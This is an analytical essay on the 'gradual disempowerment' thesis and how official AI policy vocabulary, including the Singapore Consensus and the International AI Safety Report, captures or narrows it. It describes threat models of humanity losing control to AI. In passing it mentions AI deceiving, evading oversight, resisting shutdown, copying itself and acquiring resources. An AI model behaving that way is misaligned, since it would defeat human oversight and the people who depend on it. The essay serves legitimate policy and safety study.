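# How Gradual Disempowerment Was Rendered in Official AI Policy Vocabulary

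## What gradual disempowerment claims, and a test for whether a policy term keeps it

Gradual disempowerment is a proposed path by which people could permanently lose their collective influence over the economy, culture and the state, because artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the work and thinking that those systems now need from people. It requires neither an AI that wants power nor an identifiable day when control passes, unlike the older picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a powerful system deceives its makers and seizes control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) named the idea and made the fullest argument for it. The same six people published a shorter version, *Position* (2025), in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

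Governments and international bodies seldom use the term "gradual disempowerment". They write instead about systemic risk, loss of control, human oversight, overreliance, human autonomy, societal resilience and human agency. Some of these terms may express the same claim, and others only part of it. Distinguishing them requires a fairly exact statement of the claim.

### The argument in six claims

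Kulveit and colleagues start from what they call societal systems: large structures, such as governments and markets, that people influence and that in turn shape people's future. They first claim that these systems are fairly well aligned with people today. In AI research, "alignment" usually describes whether an AI system does what people want. Here it also applies to economies and states, and means the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want. Kulveit and colleagues claim that societal systems broadly reward outcomes people prefer, but that nothing guarantees this. They do not argue that present institutions are just, and they note that markets have sustained human trafficking and ideologies have driven people to genocide.

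The second claim is that both explicit and implicit human influence keep the systems aligned. People exert explicit influence when they vote, strike, boycott companies and choose one product over another, often in order to steer the systems. Their influence is implicit when a system cannot run without their labour and thought, which tends to make it serve them. In the paper's example, a customer can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, transport workers and baristas do their jobs, mostly for their own reasons, and because the customer has money, which comes mainly from doing useful work for somebody else. No one designed this arrangement to benefit coffee drinkers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, so most transactions involve people as both buyers and workers.

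States depend on people in the same way. They need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a police officer can refuse an order. Even a dictatorship has to staff its security services with humans. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that these implicit pressures on the state matter more than elections do, and add that they are hard to notice "because we have never seen [their] absence". In culture, ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their communities lost out to others.

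The rest of the argument depends on the third claim, that both kinds of alignment weaken if the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought. For the implicit kind, this follows almost by definition. The explicit kind needs more argument, which the paper gives case by case. A strike has little force when the employer can run the business with AI. A boycott has less force when households account for a smaller share of spending. Protest is much less threatening to a state that can predict unrest and has automated the forces it would send against protesters.

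Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to know what to calculate. AI may do both, and competition gives firms a reason to let it. A firm that insists on strict human oversight falls behind competitors that hand decisions to faster and cheaper systems. The paper lists other pressures toward replacement. Developers can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay minimum wages and social contributions for people, but few equivalent costs for AI. Workers and firms also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to have soon, which makes replacement even more likely. States face similar pressure from military and economic rivalry with other states.

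Taxation is the clearest example. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has reason to educate them and hear their demands, because its revenue depends on their productivity and its tax collection on their compliance. If taxes on AI profits came to supply most of the revenue, spending on schools would no longer pay for itself in the same way, and the government would risk less by ignoring voters. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares this with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income. Citizens there engage less in politics because they aren't taxed, and the state can use its wealth to keep the loyalty of elites and the army. The comparison supports the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is. Norway, for example, was a settled democracy before it found oil and remained one. But an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, and a state with sufficiently capable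 AI might not.

A fourth claim is that societal systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people have, even if it doesn't replace them. Recommendation algorithms and A/B testing (showing different versions to different users and keeping the one that performs better) have already made online content more addictive. More capable systems could search for human weaknesses faster and leave societies less time to develop habits of resistance.

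One might hope that the systems would correct each other: the state would regulate the market, and public opinion would discipline the state. The fifth claim is that misalignment in one system can aggravate misalignment in the others. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons:

- Influence between systems can run against human interests as easily as for them. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both public policy and public attitudes.
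- A rescue can move the problem somewhere else. If a government taxes AI wealth and pays everyone an income, it makes up for lost wages, but its citizens now depend on a state that depends less on them. The state has gained economic leverage over the people it was meant to protect.
- The same incentives act on every system at once. AI companies have reason to resist regulation, states compete with one another on AI, and some people who want close relationships with AI agents are trying to reduce the stigma attached to them.

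The sixth claim is that if the systems drift far enough from human preferences, and drift together, people will likely end up unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". *Gradual Disempowerment* classes that as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. It argues that extinction could follow, because keeping people alive takes land, energy and raw materials that a machine economy might put to other uses.

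Most of the evidence for gradual disempowerment consists of mechanisms and historical analogies. The figures on wages and spending show that today's economy depends on people, which hardly anyone disputes. They cannot show what happens when that dependence ends, because it never has, and the argument is conditional from the third claim onward. The most contestable link seems to be the one between losing economic weight and losing explicit control, since citizens without jobs can still vote. Kulveit and colleagues answer that elections might continue while officials rely on AI to draft and interpret the law, and that governments would have less to lose by rolling back civil liberties than they do now. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how governments will behave, and a sceptic should question it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in such scenarios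 and argues that the scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could lose influence while living well, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Humans would keep considerable wealth in absolute terms, through capital ownership or government payments, while their share of economic decisions shrinks. GDP might grow quickly, and public services might work better, with less crime and petty corruption. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural effect to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states.

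In absolute disempowerment, the harsher outcome, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. AI-run businesses might outbid households for land and energy. Supply chains for human necessities might decay because serving other customers pays better. Laws that AI systems write for other AI systems might become impossible for citizens to follow without AI help, and officials might treat human decisions as errors or security risks to eliminate.

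The distinction matters for policy language because the usual warning signs concern welfare. A government that tracks incomes, employment and crime could detect absolute disempowerment, at least in its later stages, but might well miss relative disempowerment. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete, so pay could look reassuring for a while. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that humanity could be prosperous and numerous yet permanently disempowered, and that formal authority could persist after effective influence had gone. A policy term that refers only to harm, in the sense of injury or lost income, therefore leaves out much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

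### A five-part test

There is no agreed definition of gradual disempowerment to check a policy term against. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines the concept, even for the narrower case of military systems. Kulveit and colleagues themselves leave open how to distinguish AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and where the tipping points lie.

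The test below turns Kulveit and colleagues' argument into five questions to ask about any official term. It was devised for this reference, and no government has adopted it.

1. *Who loses influence?* In the argument the loser is humanity collectively. A person who lets a chatbot make a private decision has lost something different. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, calls the individual kind "situational disempowerment" and then traces a connection between the two. Teams of people and AI might produce work that departs from what people alone would have valued, and might still outcompete people working alone. Individual losses can thus feed the collective one. A term that stops at the individual user has not reached it.

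2. *Influence over what?* The object is a societal system, such as the economy or the state. Control over one machine is a different thing, and having it does not guarantee influence over the system, since each AI can follow its instructions correctly while the whole drifts. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) explains why the larger scale is awkward. Humanity has no central authority, no explicit objectives and no control loop that anyone designed. Control at that scale has to mean a collective capacity to set goals and to reset them, and no off switch supplies that.

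3. *What causes the loss?* People and institutions hand over work and decisions because those who do so outcompete those who do not. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes an accumulation of local delegations, many of them rational for whoever makes them. A term may also cover AI that resists its operators and still pass. It fails if it requires such an AI, or a malicious human, before it applies.

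4. *Do losses in one system worsen losses in another?* A document can list lost jobs, worse news media and weaker elections as three separate harms and never mention that the first might make the third harder to repair. The argument needs that connection, because without it a healthy state could simply fix the economy.

5. *Can people get their influence back?* Kulveit and colleagues describe an "effectively irreversible" loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is more exact here and asks for two things: the influence has gone, and no realistic means of restoring it will ever return. A low level of influence at one moment does not meet that standard. Nor does the whole process have to be irreversible from the start, since Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene now.

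Few terms will clearly pass or fail the test. The answer to a question may be missing from a definition but present in the surrounding text, and a term with a narrow legal definition may have a broader meaning in a minister's speech, so each result needs a citation to the text it applies to. Some questions also matter more than others. Gradual disempowerment requires a group that loses collectively, but a text that describes this loss accurately keeps much of the claim even if it omits feedback between systems. A failed question shows only a difference in meaning. The official body may still have had good reason to write more narrowly, for example if it needed a rule that an inspector could apply.

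### Most of the terms are older than the paper

The dates make it risky to assume that "loss of control" or "human agency" in a recent government document is a translation of Kulveit and colleagues. They are the dates of early official uses of these terms, though earlier ones may exist.

- **April 2019.** The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the work of an independent expert group, put "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements. Respect for human autonomy headed the group's ethical principles, as Ó Fathaigh (2019) reported at the time.
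- **May 2019.** Ministers of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly wealthy states, adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its current text, revised in May 2024, refers to the "autonomy of individuals" and to "capacity for human agency and oversight".
- **April 2021.** The European Commission proposed the law that became the AI Act, on a date that Digital Policy Alert gives as 21 April. Article 14 of the proposal required human oversight of high-risk systems. It also required overseers to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which is the subject of *Automation Bias & the Proposal of the EU-Regulation on AI*.
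- **October 2023.** The UK Government published a discussion paper on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, a week before it hosted an international summit on AI safety. Landi (2023), in *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?*, covered its release on 26 October. The paper has a section on loss of control, which also discusses overreliance and automation bias.
- **November 2023.** The summit devoted a roundtable to "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI", according to the chairs' summaries that the UK Government (2023) released.
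- **June 2024.** The European Union adopted the AI Act. The final text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, defines "systemic risk" by reference to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- **January 2025.** Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*.

It is harder to tell when "societal resilience" entered official policy. Kulveit and colleagues quote the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who wrote in 2024 that small AI-related harms might wear down societal resilience before a collapse. The quotation shows only that the phrase was in academic use by then.

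The British discussion paper anticipated part of the argument as well as a term. Fifteen months before *Gradual Disempowerment*, the UK Government wrote that people might increasingly hand important decisions to AI for economic and geopolitical reasons. As production came to depend on AI, the cost of restoring human control would rise. AI systems might then steer society against its long-term interests without any developer intending it, and this might be difficult to stop even if many people saw it happening. A later document that describes people giving control away may therefore be following *Gradual Disempowerment*, the British paper, or older research. *Gradual Disempowerment* credits several predecessors, including Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2019 of a "slow-rolling catastrophe", and Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, whose 2023 list of risks included a gradual handover of control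 under competitive pressure.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also drew on vocabulary already in official use. Its abstract opens with "systemic risks", and its proposals include mandatory human oversight for critical decisions and cultural norms that support human agency. Shared vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that the paper influenced policy. A citation or the phrase "gradual disempowerment" itself would be much better evidence. Failing those, one could look for an idea distinctive to the paper, such as the claim that states serve citizens partly because they need their labour.

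### What force the official texts have

Whether a word binds anyone depends on the text it appears in. The AI Act is a statute that creates legal duties, and Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts it with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that most regulators had produced. A statute's recitals, the numbered reasons that precede the articles, do not bind on their own, but courts read the articles in their light, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. Duties can also be postponed after they become law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that it delayed the obligations for high-risk systems, which include the human oversight requirement.

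A code of practice is usually subordinate to a statute. Signing the AI Act's code for general-purpose models is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the law. A government-commissioned scientific assessment reports what experts think the evidence supports and does not oblige governments or companies to act. A research agenda sets out what an institute or funder wants scientists to study, so a term in it may refer to an unanswered question.

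International declarations carry political weight but generally have no legal force. The OECD says its recommendations are not legally binding but represent a political commitment that adherents should do their best to carry out. A speech commits a government least, but a new phrase can still first appear in one, because a minister can use it without first getting other countries to agree on what it means.

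## Three views of the official vocabulary

Most of the official terms are older than *Gradual Disempowerment*, so their dates can't show whether governments use them to mean what the paper means. On one view, official language is already broad enough to include the paper's claim. On a second, it splits the claim into parts that no longer make the same claim when put together. On a third, it is narrower than the claim for good reasons. All three views are reconstructed from what scientists, ministers and critics have said about related questions. None of the people quoted below presented any of the three as a view about official vocabulary, and one of them, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has said things that support two.

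### Official terms keep the claim

One argument that the claim survived starts with who wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, a prominent scientific assessment that governments requested after the 2023 summit in Britain. The report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task) into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Its writing group includes Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of the six people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose related work that paper quotes. Advisers nominated by governments commented on drafts, but the writing group had full discretion over the content. If people who know the argument this well helped to write about systemic risk and human autonomy, it would be odd for those terms to exclude it.

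Public remarks about the assessment point the same way. At the AI summit in India in February 2026, a moderator asked Alondra Nelson, one of its senior advisers, about the benefits of looking beyond catastrophic risks. Nelson answered that the danger to democracy and social cohesion lies less in any single risk than in "the compounding of those risks together". The risks she listed included lost autonomy, manipulation and anxiety about jobs. Bengio, who chairs the assessment, added that systemic risks could also be catastrophic, perhaps more slowly, because so many people will use the systems and the social effects are so hard to anticipate. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), a rough transcript of the session, records the exchange, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* also reported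 Nelson's remark about compounding risks. Kulveit and colleagues describe recognisably the same thing, a slow catastrophe that grows out of mass adoption.

There is also a practical argument for familiar words. A minister who wants people to keep control of AI in public services can appeal to human oversight, which is already in the AI Act. To argue for preventing gradual disempowerment, the same minister would have to explain the phrase and then persuade other governments to adopt it. A government could also act on the idea without using its name. Duvenaud expressed the core of it as "Life can only get so bad when you're needed" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast.

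The authorship is weaker evidence than it looks. Bengio and colleagues caution that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any one of the writing group's 24 members. Another member is Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought. His *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticises the thesis in detail, so by the same reasoning, the assessment would reject it. Nelson's remark is better evidence because it concerns how losses combine. But Nelson was describing an unhealthy society with a strained democracy, and such a society might recover. Neither Nelson nor Bengio raised the possibility that people could lose their influence permanently.

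### Official terms dilute the claim

The opposite reading can start from the same document. Bengio and colleagues put labour markets and human autonomy in separate sections under systemic risks, and they treat loss of control elsewhere, as a kind of malfunction. The labour section covers jobs and wages. Human autonomy means people's ability to make informed choices and act on them, and the evidence concerns critical thinking, automation bias and AI companions. The decisions they put to policymakers on loss of control include what access and permissions AI systems should have in particular settings.

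Suppose a government dealt with all of this, so that displaced workers received a good income, users learned to check what chatbots tell them, and every AI agent stayed within its permissions. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, these remedies would not stop the government from needing its citizens less than it did, and it would probably come to listen to them less.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, comes nearest to stating this view, although the paper is about policy in general rather than official terms. Sahoo uses "policy myopia" to mean the habit of dealing with visible crises ahead of hidden structural problems. Urgent, emotional events such as a wave of layoffs draw attention, and repeated emergencies use up the budgets and analysts that long-term work needs, until an institution can no longer do that work. Meanwhile,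 AI systems go on applying the values that someone gave them years earlier, and nobody has the capacity left to contest those values. The usual safeguards, such as procedures for challenging automated decisions, assume that this capacity still exists.

In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity declines beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years without safeguards and within 25 to 35 years with them. These figures depend on assumptions about a world that already has human-level AI and are not a forecast. The mechanism deserves more attention than the numbers because it is a way for a government to respond sincerely to each harm and still neglect the harms' combined effect.

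Researchers can narrow the claim as easily as officials can. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Kulveit and colleagues, presents gradual disempowerment as citizens losing influence over the state, and recommends a tax on AI. It makes the same comparison with oil states, and urges legislators to pass the tax before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. A token tax might be a good idea, and it might pay for schools and pensions, but the revenue would come from AI rather than from citizens' work. By the paper's own reasoning, that would make the state more like an oil state.

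Splitting a problem does not always dilute it. Any long document needs chapters, and separate remedies add up unless a loss in one system undoes the repair in another. Whether the charge of dilution is fair therefore depends heavily on how strong that feedback is.

### Official terms should be narrow

At the Indian summit Bengio also said that scientists who write for policymakers should "only be claiming things that they're totally sure about", since a government may act on a false claim. In the labour section, Bengio and colleagues cite research from the United States and Denmark that found no relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and its overall employment. They also cite several studies that found falling employment since late 2022 among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. Bengio's rule allows scientists to report both results, but neither comes close to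 showing that states will stop needing their citizens.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, argued for a narrow focus on political grounds. According to Digital Watch, she wanted Southeast Asian governments to concentrate on "near and present dangers", because ministers lose interest in a discussion that seems too theoretical and then never learn to cooperate. She also warned that badly targeted rules make citizens think they are protected when they aren't.

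Teo's examples show what a workable rule looks like. Online platforms had said that they were not responsible for generating harmful AI images. A 2025 Singaporean law leaves that question aside and requires a platform to remove such an image once notified. For product safety, Teo pointed to IKEA, which can promise that a sofa has survived 25,000 jumps, so parents need not run the test themselves. In both cases somebody has a duty, and an inspector can check whether they met it. Gradual disempowerment gives nobody such a duty, because it results from a very large number of reasonable decisions to delegate, none of which is obviously the harmful one. An inspector would also have nothing to check, because nobody has a test for how much influence the public still has over the state.

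Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious damage. Bengio and colleagues respond by describing what researchers know and where the gaps are, without recommending policies. They also narrowed their subject to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, whereas the 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. This shifted the assessment toward uncertain risks, because they think the dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is weakest.

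The evidence dilemma only partly supports cautious wording, because waiting for stronger evidence is the worse mistake if a loss is irreversible. Bengio and colleagues give loss of control a full section, even though much of the evidence comes from laboratory studies and theory and they judge that the systems they assessed lacked the necessary capabilities. Thin evidence alone therefore does not justify leaving out a slower loss of influence.

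Evidence can also arrive fast. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", including signs of deception and of models recognising their situation. But researchers can provoke deception from a single model in a laboratory, and they cannot run the equivalent experiment on a state, so gradual disempowerment may stay theoretical for much longer. That is a fair reason for an official drafter to leave it out, so its omission is not reassuring.

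### Objections to gradual disempowerment itself

Narrow language does little harm if the thesis is wrong. A commenter on the forum LessWrong wanted more concrete scenarios and more empirical support from Kulveit and colleagues, and other critics dispute the argument itself.

Davidson mainly objects that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI or end with a few humans in charge. In rough notes from a couple of days' work, Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite successful alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. Jan Kulveit replied in *Also very rough response* that this depends on what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks the gradual disempowerment thesis survives if it means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves, and resolves conflicts between those wants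 tolerably well, but concedes the point if it means that someone has solved AI safety as a whole. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calling gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if AI is aligned to its users and developers.

Davidson remained much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. Another of the paper's authors objected that a risk can deserve attention even if it is less likely than a takeover, and Davidson qualified the wording. By then the two sides disagreed mostly about how to rank the risk.

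Much of the dispute is about money. Davidson accepts that wages would disappear but points out that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn, competition among systems that anyone can copy might drive their pay down to subsistence, or governments could tax more than half of it. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, had already considered it possible that humanity would live off its investments, but did not think a competitive AI economy would produce that outcome by default. Kulveit cites Beren's point that it is hard to track a radically changing economy with an index fund, and adds that property and redistribution both depend on the state to enforce them.

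Davidson replied that AI advisers could invest on people's behalf, and that property already depends entirely on the state. A further reply, made on Kulveit's behalf, was that this dependence would matter more because a worker who loses their savings can still earn, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Another point in that reply was that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic. Davidson took this as a sign that wealth would concentrate among the people who did have access.

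*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models property rights mathematically. In the model, property rights support repeated trade only while the AI gains more from trading than from breaking the arrangement, and its gains from trade with people fall to zero as it stops depending on them. The protection is enough only while the AI's dependence and the losses from a conflict together exceed the share of resources that humans need. In a limiting case, even a vast AI economy could not easily spare that share, because every unit left to people sets back the AI's goal. The result supports Kulveit and colleagues less than it seems to, because it concerns an AI that bargains for its own ends, and their thesis has to hold without such an AI.

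Davidson also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power. They could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. Kulveit thinks this misunderstands institutions. The person nominally in charge of a state or large company often serves it more than they direct it. The British government, for example, does many things in the King's name that he does not decide. Kulveit thinks an institution's AI systems would be aligned to the institution rather than to its head. Davidson asks why officials would not see this coming and change the AI's goals.

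A commenter objected to the example because English kings lost their power through rebellion, an execution and a forced change of monarch, which looks more like a violent takeover. This is a good point about the history, but it does less to weaken the claim that formal authority and real power can separate.

Leaders might also give up power knowingly. The co-author who objected to Davidson's ranking suggested that some would accept a century of wealth and influence in return for letting their AI take over afterwards, and that others might fail to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperation. The power that citizens lose also doesn't have to pass to their leaders. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* says that control is not always zero-sum and that several parties can lose it at once. Such joint failures are less likely while systems still depend on people, so automation would remove a safeguard.

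*How to Count AIs* (2026) relies on voters instead. It proposes a corporate form for AI agents, the "A-corp", and considers the objection that these companies would accumulate resources and hasten gradual disempowerment. It responds by suggesting redistribution, perhaps focused on people who lose their jobs, and leaves the rest to politics, since humans will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud doubted that voting would remain effective, arguing that Western states have treated people well because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. Citizens living on a state income would have to campaign constantly for a larger share, and governments that found a way to shut them out would be more stable. Duvenaud also expects governments to keep the most capable AI for themselves and leave the public with versions that cannot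 organise effective opposition. This forecast rests on one historical pattern, but the fact that elections will continue does not refute it.

Davidson expects human customers to stay in charge of culture because, even if AI produces most of what people read and watch, they will still choose what to consume and will copy those who flourish. Kulveit replies that culture shapes the preferences behind those choices, and notes that anonymous accounts with almost no money already influence what Elon Musk thinks.

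In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues count the feedback that makes problems worse but omit the feedback that corrects them. New technology has often met organised resistance, from the Luddites who attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who demanded protection from AI in 2023. The European Union's tradition of workers' rights and social security may also absorb shocks better than American institutions would, so Jedlička expects regions to take different paths rather than share one global decline. Davidson adds that a slow process leaves time to understand it and respond.

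Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated some of this, arguing that because losses in one system spread to the others, resistance becomes harder as it becomes more necessary. Duvenaud expects countries that keep people meaningfully involved to be at a competitive disadvantage, which would work against Jedlička's branching. Jedlička's examples are mixed evidence. The Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, as Jedlička acknowledges, and a screenwriters' strike works because studios need screenwriters. History gives good reason to expect resistance and some reason to think it works best early.

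A few critics deny that the loss would be bad. Davidson thinks that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, given how selfish and incompetent people can be. A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* found peaceful disempowerment much less troubling if AI agents deserve a say over the future, as human children do. Kulveit replies to Davidson that one has to specify whom the governing AI is aligned to, because people end up rubber-stamping its decisions if it is aligned to the state, and the republic becomes a personal dictatorship if it is aligned to a president.

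Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the thesis and found it more convincing than expected. In that scenario, about twenty AI companies and several rival blocs deploy AI that does not seek power but serves people imperfectly, while the culture changes to excuse the results. The most important part of the critique for official language is Davidson's concession that markets, competition and cultural change could take influence away from most people and leave a small elite in charge, without anybody setting out to seize power. Most people could lose out in this way even if humanity as a whole never loses out to machines. Terms that cover only individual users and single AI systems would also miss this.

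### Where the views part

The three views lead to different expectations about the documents. A few official texts use the phrase "gradual disempowerment" or cite the paper. If they keep the claim of a permanent, collective loss, then official bodies can write about it, which weakens the case that they had to be narrow. If they use the phrase only for harm to workers or users, they have kept the term but diluted the claim.

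Most documents use the older terms. What matters there is how each term does on the five-part test, whoever helped to write the document.

The remaining disagreement is about legal duties. A law can define a risk broadly and still require only that a company test its model or that an employee check individual decisions, without reducing the pressure to replace people. Defenders of narrow terms have a good answer if no enforceable duty could address that pressure, but a much weaker one if someone has already drafted a duty that does.

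## Documents that use the phrase itself

The clearest official use of "gradual disempowerment" is in the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities for AI safety that came out of two scientific meetings organised by Singapore. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) neither uses the phrase nor cites Kulveit and colleagues, although it appeared in May 2025, more than three months after *Gradual Disempowerment*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) does both. The two editions have the same convener, the same purpose and several of the same writers, so comparing them shows fairly directly what changed once the writers named the idea.

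### Who stands behind the Consensus

Singapore held the first meeting in April 2025 and the second in May 2026. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, supplied part of the secretariat and two of the seven writing coordinators for the second edition. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for that agency, wanted governments to concentrate on near and present dangers. It seems easier to include a risk that nobody can yet measure in a research agenda than in a ministerial discussion.

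More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed in 2026. They included staff of the European Union's AI Office, the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes, India's information technology ministry and a Chinese government research academy, as well as employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. All of them took part "in their individual capacities", so their contributions do not commit their employers to anything in the text or necessarily reflect their employers' views.

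The writers sent drafts to a steering committee and to the participants, and revised them over several rounds to find points of broad agreement. A sentence that survived this process probably had no determined opponent, but that does not mean that 100 people believe it. Casper and Mindermann add that the contributors disagree about how to rank the priorities. The Consensus creates no legal duty and commits no money, though its writers hope it will inform research funding.

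None of the six people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* is a named contributor to the Consensus, so it is better evidence that others adopted the idea than the *International AI Safety Report*, whose writing group included two of them. The Consensus does have at least one indirect connection to the paper through Tan Zhi Xuan, a contributor based in Singapore who co-wrote another of the works that the Consensus cites on gradual disempowerment. The idea may have come through Tan, though the text doesn't show who drafted which paragraph.

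### The 2025 edition: control that people give away

In section 1.7, Tegmark and colleagues define loss of control as advanced AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The definition covers both AI that actively undermines control and "passively ceding control", the second of which resembles gradual disempowerment.

The rest of the section does not discuss the passive kind. Tegmark and colleagues want researchers to assess abilities such as evading oversight, persuading people, acquiring money and computing power, and carrying out cyberattacks. They also want to know how often AI systems use such abilities against their developers' wishes. Researchers who did only this work would learn a good deal about whether an AI could escape, but almost nothing about whether people were handing their decisions to it.

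Tegmark and colleagues assembled their draft from existing research agendas, including the first *International AI Safety Report* and lists of priorities from AI companies and the British safety institute. That process could easily have missed a paper only a few months old. Their definition also already included ceding control passively, so it could accommodate a theory of how that might happen without being rewritten. The omission is therefore not evidence that they rejected the work of Kulveit and colleagues.

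### The 2026 edition: two passages

In 2026 Casper and Mindermann kept the definition almost word for word, now in section 1.4, and described more ways loss of control could happen. For example, people might deliberately release highly autonomous agents, and some agents can already earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. In the last scenario, for which they cite Kulveit and colleagues, AI systems gradually acquire more economic, cultural and governmental influence. Casper and Mindermann see value in "understanding gradual disempowerment dynamics" and in discussions among scientists and people who work on governance about how to maintain meaningful human control over institutions.

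A smaller edit also suggests this. In 2025, assessing loss of control was said to depend "heavily" on forecasting AI's ability to undermine control, but in 2026 "heavily" became "partly".

The second passage is in section 4.3, on infrastructure and institutions for AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision). Casper and Mindermann want institutions to help avoid "gradual human disempowerment due to AI economic competition and cultural displacement". They suggest adapting markets to AI participants, building systems of reputation, mediation and contracts for agents, and setting up bodies to give guidance on acceptable AI behaviour. They are unsure whether existing institutions will adapt quickly enough to use such designs.

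The five-part test gives different results for the two passages.

| Question | Section 1.4, on loss of control | Section 4.3, on institutions for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses influence? | People collectively | People collectively |
| Over what? | The economy, culture and government | The economy and culture |
| By what cause? | Not stated | Competition from AI and cultural displacement |
| Do losses reinforce one another? | Not stated | Not stated |
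| Can people get it back? | "No clear path", under the definition of loss of control | Not stated |

By placing gradual disempowerment under loss of control, the Consensus keeps two parts of the original claim, that the loss is collective and that there is no clear way back from it. The second is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by "effectively irreversible". If Casper and Mindermann had discussed the idea under labour markets, it might have become a problem of lost wages.

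Section 1.4 describes AI systems gaining influence but leaves out the reason for expecting people to lose it, which is that institutions would stop needing them. One can happen without the other. In a scenario that Tom Davidson conceded was plausible, most people lose influence to a small elite, and an observer who measured only the influence of AI systems could miss the loss. The section also omits the feedback between systems.

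The remedies in section 4.3 only partly address the problem. Reputation systems and contracts make agents more trustworthy, and guidance on acceptable behaviour helps keep them within legal and social norms. Even if these remedies worked perfectly, a company could still replace its accounts department with agents that keep every contract and break no law, and the accountants would lose the leverage that came from being needed. Casper and Mindermann come closer to this problem when they mention AI competition that is misaligned with the public good. Adapting market mechanisms might address such competition, depending on what the new mechanisms reward.

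Casper and Mindermann also treat the two kinds of loss of control very differently as research problems. For the active kind, they cite experiments on whether AI systems can copy themselves, resist shutdown or improve the software around them. They regard these as early evidence about particular abilities, not as proof that current systems could cause a full loss of control. For the gradual kind, they propose understanding and conversation, but no measurement, threshold or experiment.

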